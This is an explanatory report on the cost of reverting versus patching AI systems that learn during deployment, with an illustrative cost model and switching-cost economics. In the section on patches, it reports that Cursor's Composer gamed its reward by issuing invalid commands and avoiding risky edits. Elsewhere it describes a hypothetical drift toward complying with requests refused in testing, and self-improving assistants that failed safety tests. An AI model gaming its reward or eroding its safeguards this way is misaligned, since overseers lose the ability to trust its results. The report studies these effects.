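# The rising cost of reverting an AI system that has learned on the job

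## What a deployed AI system learns, and what reverting it undoes

On-the-job learning is the lasting improvement that a deployed AI system gains from the work it does for its users. Suppose a company uses a software agent to answer customers' questions. Over six months, the agent learns which products customers confuse, which courier loses parcels, and how the support staff want it to word a refusal. Then the staff discover that the agent has been promising refunds that company policy does not allow. The company still has a copy of the agent from the start of the six months that makes no such promises. Restoring that copy would remove the fault, but the company would also lose everything the agent has learned since then.

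Restoring an earlier version of an AI system that learns on the job erases learning that its owner and users value, so they have a reason to repair the current version instead. That reason grows stronger the longer the system has been learning, because they have more to lose.

### The usual life cycle

The problem has hardly arisen for most AI models, because they do not learn from use. A modern model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights until the network responds usefully. As the news publication Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* in January 2026, the weights of a leading model stay fixed after release, so a user who praises an answer does not change them.

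*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on code up to a cut-off date, freezes its weights, tests whether it will write malware and whether its code is secure, and releases it. Users then work with the same version for months while the developer collects feedback, trains a second version and tests it before release. Because the weights are frozen, the test results stay valid until the next release. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (September 2025), puts the usual interval between releases at a few months.

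A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system that its owner can restore later. Reversion, also known as rollback, means replacing the current system with an earlier checkpoint. The owner of a frozen model loses little by reverting, because the model has not learned anything from use. The owner gives up whatever the newer version did better, but the file still exists, and the developer can fix it and release it again. Old and new versions can also run side by side. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Reverting still has some downside, because people grow attached to a model's manner, as the protests showed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025.

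Continual learning is a system's ability to keep updating itself from experience while retaining what it learned before. A CodeBot with this ability would adjust its weights as users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions. By month six it would differ from the month-one version, the only version the evaluators tested.

### Where a system keeps what it learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) uses *z* for the internal state of such a system, meaning everything carried over from the past that affects what the system does next, including earlier messages, memories and weights. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). The same question can get a different answer in June than in January because *z* has changed. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value. In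 these terms, a complete checkpoint is a copy of *z*, and reversion sets *z* back to that copy. The accumulated state is everything the system has added to *z* since deployment, including skills and plain facts, such as a customer's billing record.

The shortest-lived part of *z* is the current context, the text available to the model during one session: the user's messages, the model's replies, and any documents it has opened. By Transformer's estimate, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 25 novels' worth of text. A model can pick up a user's wishes from the context and follow them for the rest of the session, but the context is lost when the session ends. A checkpoint of the context is a transcript with its attachments. Reverting the context erases at most the later part of one session, and a user can do much the same by opening a new session.

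A system with text memory saves notes, instructions or skill files outside the model and reads them in later sessions, while the model's weights stay fixed. A checkpoint has to contain the files as they stood on a given day. It should also record the model and standing instructions used with them, because another model may act differently on the same notes. Reverting to the checkpoint erases every note written since that day and undoes every later edit.

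Some products already offer this as a routine function. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a memory feature for agents that businesses build on its Claude models. The feature stores memories as ordinary files and logs every change, including which agent wrote a memory and in which session. Developers can export the files, return to an earlier version, or remove a single passage from the history. This makes text memory comparatively easy to repair, because if one note causes the harm, someone can delete it.

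In practice the notes are not always so easy to separate. In many products a background process condenses many conversations into one summary, so a single bad conversation may have affected several sentences. Deleting the conversation does not immediately undo those effects. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that the memory summary built from a deleted chat can remain for 30 more days.

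A weight update stores learning by changing the model's numerical parameters, so the checkpoint is a copy of the weights. That copy can be small. With a popular technique called low-rank adaptation, developers leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, which Transformer compares in size to a short phone video. Saving such a copy every day would take little storage, but reverting to one erases everything the later updates taught, good and bad. Developers can't simply delete the bad parts from the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens the attempt to brain surgery and writes that nobody knows how to do it reliably. It adds that the model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its skills, so ordinary learning can erode the safety training.

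Supporters of weight updates accept that difficulty because they think some expertise will not fit into notes. Others expect text memory to be enough.

How much a reversion destroys depends partly on how many users share what the system has learned. Text memory and weight updates can each belong to one user or serve all users, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note. If a thousand firms have taught one shared model, restoring last spring's weights to fix a fault that affects one of them removes what all thousand have taught it since. A system can also learn in several places at once. If an engineer restores the weights but leaves the notes alone, the old model will keep reading what the faulty one wrote.

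### Other ways to deal with a fault

A patch is a change meant to fix a fault while keeping the current system and its accumulated state. For the support agent, a patch might be a corrected note on refunds, a filter that blocks unauthorised promises, or further training. The company could also wipe the agent's entire memory or replace the underlying model with a newer one. People sometimes call all of these a "reset", but they affect what the agent has learned in different ways.

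| Action | Effect on the accumulated state | Effect on the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Everything gained after the checkpoint goes; earlier learning stays | Goes, if the checkpoint is older than the fault |
| Patch | Stays | Goes, if the repair works |
| Full memory wipe | All text memory goes, whatever its age | Goes if it lay in the notes; stays if it lies in the weights |
| Replacement by a newer model | Notes can move to the new model; learning in the old weights does not | Uncertain; a bad note can move across too |

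A wipe is the bluntest of these, and it can be irreversible. According to i-SCOOP, permanently deleting a memory store on Anthropic's service also deletes all its saved versions. Archiving a store keeps the contents but makes them read-only, and no command reverses it.

The clearest published examples of patches to a model that learns through its weights come from the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Software converts those reactions into a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. At first the training process discarded every attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask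 clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score.

Both times the engineers corrected the scoring, and they do not mention returning to an earlier checkpoint. This is weak evidence that they were trying to preserve what Composer had learned, because reverting alone would not have helped. Under the same scoring, a restored Composer would probably have learned the same tricks again.

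### Faults that are older than their discovery

In the refund example, the company knew it had a clean copy, but often nobody knows when a fault began. If the agent picked up its refund habit in month two and the staff noticed in month six, the copy from month five also contains the habit. The staff have to go back to the copy from month one and lose about five months of learning. Because the loss depends on how long ago the fault began, they lose this much even if they revert the agent within a day of noticing.

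*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a real, small-scale case. Illingworth, who follows research on AI and education, had told an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out. There was no error message, so the only sign of the problem was the missing papers. The cause was one line near the top of a memory file. Illingworth could fix the problem by changing that line, whereas restoring the file to a version from before the line was added would have deleted every useful note added since.

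A fault in the weights may have no such line and no clear date of origin. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how one could develop. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have honest reasons. A system that learns from user satisfaction becomes slightly readier to comply each time, and after thousands of conversations it complies with requests it refused in testing. Because each checkpoint is a little worse than the one before, finding the last acceptable one requires testing many of them, which is possible only if the company kept them.

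Age does not guarantee value, though, because accumulated notes can be clutter. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report on agent memory in which two AI models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won a single badge, the game's marker of progress, while the other kept nine files and won four. The players were different models, so the number of files may not explain the result. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, advises users to clean out their chatbots' memories regularly, but also finds that a new AI needs a good deal of input before it gives suitable answers. An owner who reverts a system may therefore lose a lot of state, only part of which is worth saving.

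### How products learned in late 2026

Persistent text memory had become ordinary by then. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, acquired it in stages. From April 2024 the chatbot could save facts, mostly when a user asked it to. From April 2025 a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, also drew on past conversations without any request. In June 2026 OpenAI began introducing a version that uses dreaming to keep the whole memory up to date. Gemini and Claude also have persistent memory.

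Agents that keep working between conversations depend more heavily on memory. OpenAI launched such agents, called dots, in September 2026 with *Introducing dots*, including specialist dots for organisations. A dot starts with what ChatGPT's memory already contains and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. By 2 December, dots had reached Plus subscribers worldwide and were on by default for large corporate customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

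The online retailer Rakuten told Anthropic that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent and their cost by 27 per cent. If that figure for errors is right, an agent stripped of its memory would make about 33 such errors for every one it makes now. In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process, also named dreaming, that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes in an agent's memory, with or without a person's approval. In tests at the legal software company Harvey, agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a page of notes on the feature, each run writes a new store and leaves the old one intact, so the old store can serve as a checkpoint. Dreaming was still a research preview in October.

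Routine weight updates had reached far fewer products. The main example is Cursor, which its owner SpaceX had renamed Grok Build by December (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). In 2025 its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next. The cycle takes about five hours for Composer, a larger model. Engineers collect billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, compute new weights, run a set of tests and release the result if nothing important has become worse. In one comparison with live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Narrower products are moving the same way. Automation World's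 *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature for cameras that inspect goods in factories.

Composer still follows the old life cycle in that each version passes its tests before users get it, but the train-freeze-evaluate-deploy cycle runs several times a day. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose definition of continual learning excludes new releases by a developer, described weight changes after deployment as a matter of research. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter survey from the same year, counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of learning from use, and names customer support among the clearest early markets. It finds that memory and revised instructions are already arriving, but that firms want good answers on privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback before they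 trust weight updates.

If a company's support agent learned how the company works in late 2026, what it learned would therefore most likely be stored in files. Models whose weights learn from a single customer's work were further off, and the disruption from reverting them would be hardest to reduce. Cursor's Composer had the fastest published update cycle of any large coding model, but in March Cursor was still only exploring versions for particular organisations.

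## The argument as a decision between patching and reverting

According to the argument, owners of a system that has learned on the job will prefer patching it to reverting it, and this preference will grow stronger as the system ages. The argument depends on four premises: the learning has value, reverting destroys it, the system accumulates more of it over time, and whoever makes the decision also bears the loss.

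*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay on how systems that learn on the job would change the AI industry, compares replacing an AI that has worked in a company for months with firing an employee who knows the organisation and training a new one from scratch. The comparison is about customers who change supplier, but it also applies to a company that restores last January's version of the same agent, because that version lacks what the agent has learned since.

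Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) reached a similar result in economics. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* models someone who becomes more productive by using a technology and can switch to a better one at any time. Switching destroys part of the person's expertise, and a bigger leap destroys more. In the earlier working paper, Jovanovic and Nyarko found that a person with a lot of expertise may do best never to switch, while a beginner may switch repeatedly and end up ahead. An owner who reverts an AI system gives up expertise to remove a fault, not to get a better technology, but the trade-off has the same form.

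### What reverting costs

The following model is an illustration constructed for this text, with invented figures. After *t* weeks on the job, a system's learning brings its owner a weekly benefit of

A(1 − e^(−kt))

where *A* is the highest weekly benefit the learning can reach and *k* sets how quickly the system approaches it. Let *A* be $10,000 and *k* be 0.1. The learning is then worth about $3,300 a week after four weeks and $9,300 a week after 26. The system learns quickly at first, then more slowly as it runs out of things to learn.

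Suppose the owner reverts the system at week *t* to a copy with no on-the-job learning, and the copy relearns along the same curve. After another *s* weeks the copy has *s* weeks of learning, whereas the original would have had *t* + *s*. The difference in weekly benefit is

A(1 − e^(−k(t+s))) − A(1 − e^(−ks)) = A(1 − e^(−kt)) e^(−ks)

On the day of the reversion, *s* is zero, so the owner loses the entire weekly benefit. The gap then shrinks by about a tenth each week as the copy catches up.

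The total loss is the sum of these weekly gaps over all the weeks that follow. Only the factor e^(−ks) changes with *s*, and it adds up to 1/*k*, so the value of the learning lost is

L(t) = (A/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

With the figures above, *L* is about $33,000 at four weeks and $92,600 at 26 weeks. It never exceeds *A*/*k*, which is $100,000, or ten weeks of the full benefit. The sum has no end date, but 95 per cent of the loss falls in the first 30 weeks after the reversion.

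### When patching becomes cheaper

Suppose the fault would cause $200,000 of harm if the owner did nothing. A patch would prevent 80 per cent of that harm, leaving $40,000, and reverting would prevent all of it. Either action costs $5,000 to carry out. The comparison excludes harm that has already happened, because neither action undoes it.

Patching costs society $45,000 in total, whatever the system's age. Reverting costs $5,000 plus *L*(*t*). The two costs are equal when *L*(*t*) reaches $40,000, at about 5.1 weeks, and patching is cheaper after that.

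If the firm bears only half the harm and customers or strangers bear the rest, the harm left by a patch costs the firm $20,000 instead of $40,000. The firm still bears all of the lost learning, so its own cut-off comes when *L* reaches $20,000, at about 2.2 weeks.

| Weeks of learning | Cost of reverting | Cost of patching to society | Cost of patching to the firm | Cheaper for society | Cheaper for the firm |
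|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $23,100 | $45,000 | $25,000 | Revert | Revert |
| 4 | $38,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 | Revert | Patch |
| 26 | $97,600 | $45,000 | $25,000 | Patch | Patch |

Between 2.2 and 5.1 weeks, the firm patches even though reverting would cost society less. At week four, patching saves the firm about $13,000 but leaves outsiders with $20,000 of harm that reverting would have prevented, a net loss to society of about $7,000. After 5.1 weeks, patching costs society less than reverting, so a firm that refuses to revert an old system is not necessarily neglecting anyone, although outsiders still bear half of the remaining harm.

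Because *L* has a ceiling, a bad enough fault justifies reversion however old the system is. In this example, the fault would have to cause more than $500,000 of harm, since a patch would then leave more than $100,000 of it. But the firm counts only half of the remaining harm. For a fault that would cause $600,000 of harm, the firm would switch to patching after about nine weeks, while reversion would remain better for society at any age. The firm would revert at any age only if the fault would cause more than $1 million of harm.

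The bias can also be towards reverting. A supplier that runs one shared model for many customers may lose little when a revert erases what the agents have learned about how each customer works. If the supplier bears a tenth of the lost learning and half the harm, it will revert at any age, even after week 5.1, when patching would be better for society. The firm in the main example leans towards patching because it bears a larger share of the lost learning than of the harm.

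### Late detection and missing checkpoints

These figures assume that the only clean copy dates from the system's first day. If a clean checkpoint exists from week *c*, the restored system already has *c* weeks of learning, and the loss falls to

(A/k)(e^(−kc) − e^(−kt))

Reverting at week 26 to a checkpoint from week 20 destroys learning worth about $6,100, while reverting to one from week 8 destroys about $37,500 worth. At week 26, reverting is cheaper for society than patching if the clean checkpoint dates from after week 7.5, and cheaper for the firm if it dates from after week 12.9. A fault that began in the early weeks is the most expensive to fix by reverting, because the system did most of its learning then.

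The claim that reverting costs more as a system ages is weaker when the owner has a recent clean copy. If that copy is always four weeks old, reverting destroys about $22,100 of learning at week 8 but only $3,700 at week 26, because an older system has learned less in its latest four weeks. When learning levels off, the cost rises with age only if the owner has to go further back in an older system.

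That may well happen. A slow drift like CodeBot's growing readiness to comply begins long before anyone notices it. Systems that have been running longer are also harder to test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that developers can put a new model through thousands of artificial scenarios but would struggle to imitate a memory built up over months of real work. They could test the system regularly during deployment, but that would take a lot of resources.

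Automatic alarms can miss a fault too. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested one on robots whose skills kept updating. The researchers put three faulty updates into each of four runs and had the system revert whenever performance fell more than 15 per cent below its recent level. The alarm caught every fault in three runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were too small to trigger it.

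Engineers who run supercomputers have a formula for the same problem. A long calculation can suffer a silent error, which corrupts the data without stopping the machine, so the latest saved copy may already be corrupt. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, put the average time lost to each error at

T/2 + μ_d + D + R

where *T* is the time between checkpoints, μ_d is the average delay before anyone detects the error, and *D* and *R* are the time the machine is down and the time it takes to restore the copy. The error strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average, which explains the first term. If a company saved its agent every four weeks and took six weeks to notice a fault, it would lose about eight weeks of learning on average. Saving the agent every day would cut that only to about six.

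Aupy and colleagues also found that the best interval between checkpoints is roughly √(2Cμ_e), where *C* is the time it takes to save a copy and μ_e is the average time between errors. The detection delay does not appear in this formula because the machine loses that time at every error, however often it saves. More frequent checkpoints therefore cannot make up for slow detection. An owner who detects faults slowly needs to keep old copies for longer, because if the fault is older than every copy kept, the work has to restart from the beginning. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) needs only two copies because it assumes that every error is detected within one checkpoint interval.

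Saving a text memory takes little time, so checkpoints can be very close together. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. They say that in most existing agent memory, new information overwrites the old and earlier states cannot be restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, likewise found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered.

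Anthropic's version history for agent memory partly fills the gap, and Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar service, which saves a read-only revision each time it creates or changes a memory. But revisions of single memories do not amount to a copy of the whole memory on a given day. According to the announcement *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, customers also have only 48 hours to recover a memory deleted by accident.

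### Keeping some of the learning

An owner who reverts may be able to keep some of what the system has learned. The carry-over share is the fraction of the value of accumulated learning that the owner can safely move into the restored version. If that share is 90 per cent, an owner who reverts at week 26 loses a tenth of $92,600. Carrying out the reversion costs another $5,000, for a total of about $14,300. A patch costs $45,000, so reverting is cheaper again.

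At week 26, reverting becomes cheaper than patching for society once the owner can carry over 57 per cent of the value of what the system has learned, and for the firm once the owner can carry over 78 per cent. Better tools for transferring that learning would therefore bring the firm's choice closer to society's without changing who pays for harm, provided that the owner can separate the learning from the fault.

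*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) shows one way to do this within a single long task. When an agent goes wrong, the method restores an earlier state of the task but keeps the agent's lessons in a memory outside the checkpoint. The agent can then reuse a route it found on the failed attempt. The memory leaves out claims about the agent's current position or resources, since the rollback has made them false. A company reverting its support agent would have to sort the agent's notes similarly, keeping the note about which courier loses parcels and leaving out any refund habit.

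### If learning never levels off

The $100,000 ceiling exists because the weekly benefit levels off. If the benefit instead grew by $1,000 every week without limit, a system reverted at week 26 would bring in $26,000 a week less than an unreverted one. It would never catch up, because both would keep improving at the same pace. Over the following year, the owner would lose about $1.35 million, and reverting at week 52 would double that loss. With no ceiling on the cost of reverting, patching eventually becomes cheaper however serious the fault, as long as the harm left by the patch doesn't grow as well.

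The evidence so far favours levelling off. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gave AI agents 134 demanding tasks, from software engineering to games, and let them work on each for at least 12 hours with regular feedback. Average scores followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and runs of up to 72 hours on some tasks showed the same pattern. The best S-curve differed from the observed scores by 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of time. The Weibull, an S-curve that includes the formula A(1 − e^(−kt)) as a special case, differed by 0.40.

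Studies of agents that carry experience from one task to the next find a similar slowdown. In *Synergy* (2026), agents worked through the same set of tasks 8 to 15 times and made more than 70 per cent of their total gain by the fifth pass. An agent in *RPMS* (2026) improved from 35.8 to 42.5 per cent on new household tasks after three rounds of practice, with most of the gain in the first two. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) considered people's productivity growth on any single process likely to be bounded too.

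All of this concerns a fixed set of tasks or a single process, where a learner must eventually run out of things to learn. A support agent whose company keeps adding products and giving it new duties might go on gaining value for years, and a straight line could describe that growth better than a curve that levels off.

### Learning that loses its value

What a system has learned can also go out of date, and the model's curve allows for this. If an agent each week learns things worth an extra $1,000 a week, while a tenth of what it already knows becomes useless, its weekly benefit follows exactly the curve A(1 − e^(−kt)) with the original figures. The benefit levels off at $10,000, when the losses match the gains. If the agent's knowledge went stale twice as fast, the weekly benefit would level off at $5,000, and the learning lost by reverting could never be worth more than $25,000. Reverting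 would then be cheaper for society than patching, whatever the agent's age. Reverting an agent therefore sacrifices less learning when its business changes quickly.

Stale knowledge can be worse than useless, because the agent may still act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday situations in which later events had made something in memory outdated. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. Agents can also fail to use correct knowledge. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system gave the agent the correct, current fact in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

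*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the premise that learning accumulates. In its experiments, agents solved a long series of visual puzzles and managed their own notes along the way. With each of four models, the notes helped at first and then helped less. An agent running on GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent of test puzzles without notes. With notes, it solved 80 per cent at its best but 68 per cent after 400 steps, when its owner would have gained by wiping the memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, at 48 per cent against 40, but it had reached 58 per cent earlier.

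Zhang and colleagues traced the decline to the repeated rewriting of notes, which dropped useful details and turned narrow lessons into general rules. They held that the experience itself remained useful. For such an agent, the cost of reverting rises for a while, then falls, and can become negative. Since the peak came at different levels for different models, an owner can't tell which stage an agent has reached from the age of its memory. Comparing the agent's work with and without its notes would be a better guide.

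### Learning the lessons again, and the fault

In the model, a restored system relearns at its original pace, but a real one may learn faster the second time. If it relearned twice as fast until it caught up, reverting at week 26 would destroy about $43,000 of learning instead of $92,600, and patching would still be slightly cheaper for society. At three times the original pace, the loss would be about $27,000, and reverting would be cheaper.

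A reverted agent could plausibly relearn faster from saved records. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could already solve without notes. When it rewrote its notes after every puzzle, using correct solutions, its score on those puzzles fell to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. A company that has kept its agent's work logs could therefore restore a clean copy and rebuild the notes from the logs in one pass, and the new notes might even be better than the old ones.

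But a reverted system may learn the fault again from the logs or from its users. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that rewrote their own instructions, memory or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. They were asked only to be more efficient, thorough or consistent, never to do anything unsafe. The assistants that had learned completed 47.2 per cent of later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for identical assistants that had not. They also failed 43.9 per cent of the safety tests, while the others failed none. One assistant had built a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

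The researchers had searched for tasks that would produce this contrast, so 43.9 per cent is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the learning assistants failed about 32 per cent of the time and the others about 24 per cent. This smaller gap still suggests that the feedback that makes an agent more useful can also make it less safe. A restored agent would return to the same users and feedback.

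At week four, reverting costs society about $7,000 less than patching, but that advantage disappears if there is more than a 3.5 per cent chance that the restored agent will relearn the fault and cause the full $200,000 of harm. An owner who reverts therefore usually also has to fix whatever taught the system the fault, as Cursor's engineers did when they corrected Composer's scoring.

A patch faces the same problem if it leaves the source of the fault in place. *Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted an itinerary from a personal health assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes without activity, an entry was back because the assistant had extracted the information again from the original messages, which were still available.

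### When the repair or the reversion fails

A patch that "removes 80 per cent of the harm" could always leave a fifth of the harm, or it could have an 80 per cent chance of working completely. The average cost is $45,000 in both cases. But if the patch either works or fails, and the owner finds out which before any further harm occurs, the owner can try the patch first and revert only if it fails. This costs about $12,600 on average at week four, against $38,000 for reverting immediately, and about $24,500 at week 26. Trying the patch first is the best choice at almost any age, provided that the owner can quickly tell if it has failed. Immediate reversion makes most sense when a failed patch could go unnoticed for months, or when the fault could do most of its damage all at once.

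Published results on patches vary widely. *Safe Personal RSI* gave models risky new instructions and then tried to repair those instructions. None of 20 repairs made from ready-written clauses passed the checks. One repair written by a language model did pass, and it cut violations from 9 in 84 simulated attacks to none, but a simple handwritten rule did equally well. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for improving small models in use. When the system added 17 training examples to correct two remaining errors, accuracy fell from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent, and it rolled back instead of adding more examples. *ANNEAL* (2026) had better results, with no rollbacks among the patches it accepted, but it accepted only patches that had already passed several checks. All of these studies had tests that could expose a bad repair immediately, which the owner of an agent with an unfamiliar fault may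 not have.

Reversion can fail too. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback on robot control software after an upgrade had run into problems such as noisy sensors or slow motors. Rollback succeeded in 79.6 per cent of attempts, and the robots' performance recovered only partly. If reverting the support agent also removed only 80 per cent of the harm, it would have no advantage over a patch at any age and would destroy the learning.

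*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a full recovery may need besides the old checkpoint, including the right versions of connected tools and a memory format that the checkpoint can read. The longer the system has been in service, the more of these are likely to have changed, which makes reverting harder. If these changes made reverting $10,000 more expensive to carry out than patching, society's cut-off would move from 5.1 weeks to about 3.6.

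Restoring a checkpoint will not reverse effects outside the system, such as payments it has made or files it has deleted, though the owner may be able to compensate for them. For such actions, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends stricter controls before an update goes live.

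## What the economics of switching costs predicts

A company that changes its AI supplier loses much the same learning as it would by restoring an early version of its system. Economists have studied the cost of changing suppliers for decades, in markets from banking to printer ink. Their theory predicts how suppliers will price an AI system that learns on the job, and has implications for how they will respond to faults.

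A switching cost is what a customer loses by moving from one supplier to another, apart from the price. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that it arises whenever a customer makes an investment in one seller that they would have to repeat with another, such as the time spent learning a software package. On-the-job learning fits this definition well, because the customer has spent months correcting its agent and a rival's agent would need many of the same corrections.

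### Cheap at first, expensive later

Suppose two equally good suppliers can each run a support agent for $10,000 a year, and a customer needs one for two years. In the first year, the agent learns things that will be worth $3,000 to the customer in the second. When the second year begins, the other supplier offers a new agent for $10,000. The customer would lose that $3,000 by switching, so its current supplier can charge almost $13,000 and keep the business.

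Both suppliers expect that profit, so they compete for the customer at the outset. They cut the first-year price to $7,000, where the early loss cancels the later profit. The customer pays $20,000 over the two years, the same as if switching cost nothing.

Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that in the simplest models it does customers no harm overall, and that competition for new customers can even be fiercer than ordinary competition. But Klemperer thinks the early discount is usually smaller than the later mark-up. A supplier that wins no customers today can still expect to win some of its rivals' customers later, so it has less reason to give away all its future profit now. Customers who expect to pay more later are also less attracted by a discount. If the suppliers cut the first-year price to only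 $9,000, the customer pays $22,000 in total.

Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, although a few laboratory experiments suggested that they do. The effect also depends on whether a supplier can charge old and new customers different prices. If it can't, a supplier with many existing customers tends to set a high price for everyone, because it has more to gain from those customers than from winning new ones. A newcomer can then undercut it.

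The longer an AI system learns on the job, the more the customer loses by switching suppliers. In the patch-or-revert model, 26 weeks of learning were worth about $92,600. If a rival offered an identical but untrained system at the usual price, the current supplier could charge up to that much more in total before the customer would gain by switching.

### Lock-in in insurance and cloud computing

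Some of the most careful measurements of switching costs come from health insurance, where researchers can see which plans people could have chosen. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Handel studied employees of one large firm that had changed its insurance options. LSE's summary of the research, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), describes a comparison of two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. One group joined the firm in the year premiums rose, so they had to choose a plan at the new prices. The other group had joined a year earlier, and many of them would stay in the comprehensive plan unless they chose another.

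The newer employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan. After allowing for people's health and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that employees missed savings averaging $2,032 a year through inertia, which may include inattention as well as the trouble of changing plans. This finding suggests that customers may keep an AI system longer than the value of its learning justifies.

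*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* examined how customer inertia affects prices on California's public insurance exchange, where four insurers dominate. The study estimated that the cost of inertia was 44 per cent of the average premium, and that premiums would fall by 13.2 per cent without it. The fall would be much smaller if insurers had little power over prices, so lock-in seems to cost customers most when they have few suppliers to choose from.

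Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software over the internet, is closer to AI. As the theory predicts, cloud providers competed mainly for customers who were moving to the cloud for the first time, according to the 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

The UK's competition authority, the CMA, then investigated the same market, and its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. Customers had to pay to move their data out, and providers' services differed too much to substitute easily for one another. The two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent above the competitive level, UK customers would be overpaying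 by about £500 million a year.

Low switching and high profits do not by themselves show how much a customer would lose by moving, because satisfied customers also stay and few companies can afford to build rival data centres. The CMA still concluded that the barriers locked customers into their first choice of provider.

### Whether AI customers will be locked in

In late 2026 most business customers could still change AI models easily. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's. Patel expects this to change once models learn from each customer's work, because replacing a model would then be like firing an employee. Suppliers could then demand high margins. Before raising prices, they might subsidise companies that let models learn from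 their work, and they might keep the best models from companies that refuse. Patel expects companies to see the danger, but they may have to choose between accepting lock-in and giving up a system that improves with use.

Narayanan and Kapur reach a similar view in *Up the Stack*, starting from price competition. They argue that leading models are so alike and easy to swap that competition will push the price of using one down towards the cost of running it. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to sell products that customers can't easily leave. Even if the underlying model remains easy to replace, the memory, documents, skills and working procedures that build up around it may not be.

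Narayanan and Kapur's extreme case is a digital worker embedded in every team of a company. It would learn a great deal that nobody had written down, and the company effectively could not fire it unless the supplier had made that knowledge portable. They suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first release from a major AI company to work like such a worker.

It is an open question how long customers will stay locked in to an AI agent that has learned on the job. Much of the data an agent needs sits in established business systems, such as those of Salesforce and SAP, which AI companies don't control. Common technical standards could also make agents easier to replace, and experienced corporate buyers will demand portability before they sign a contract.

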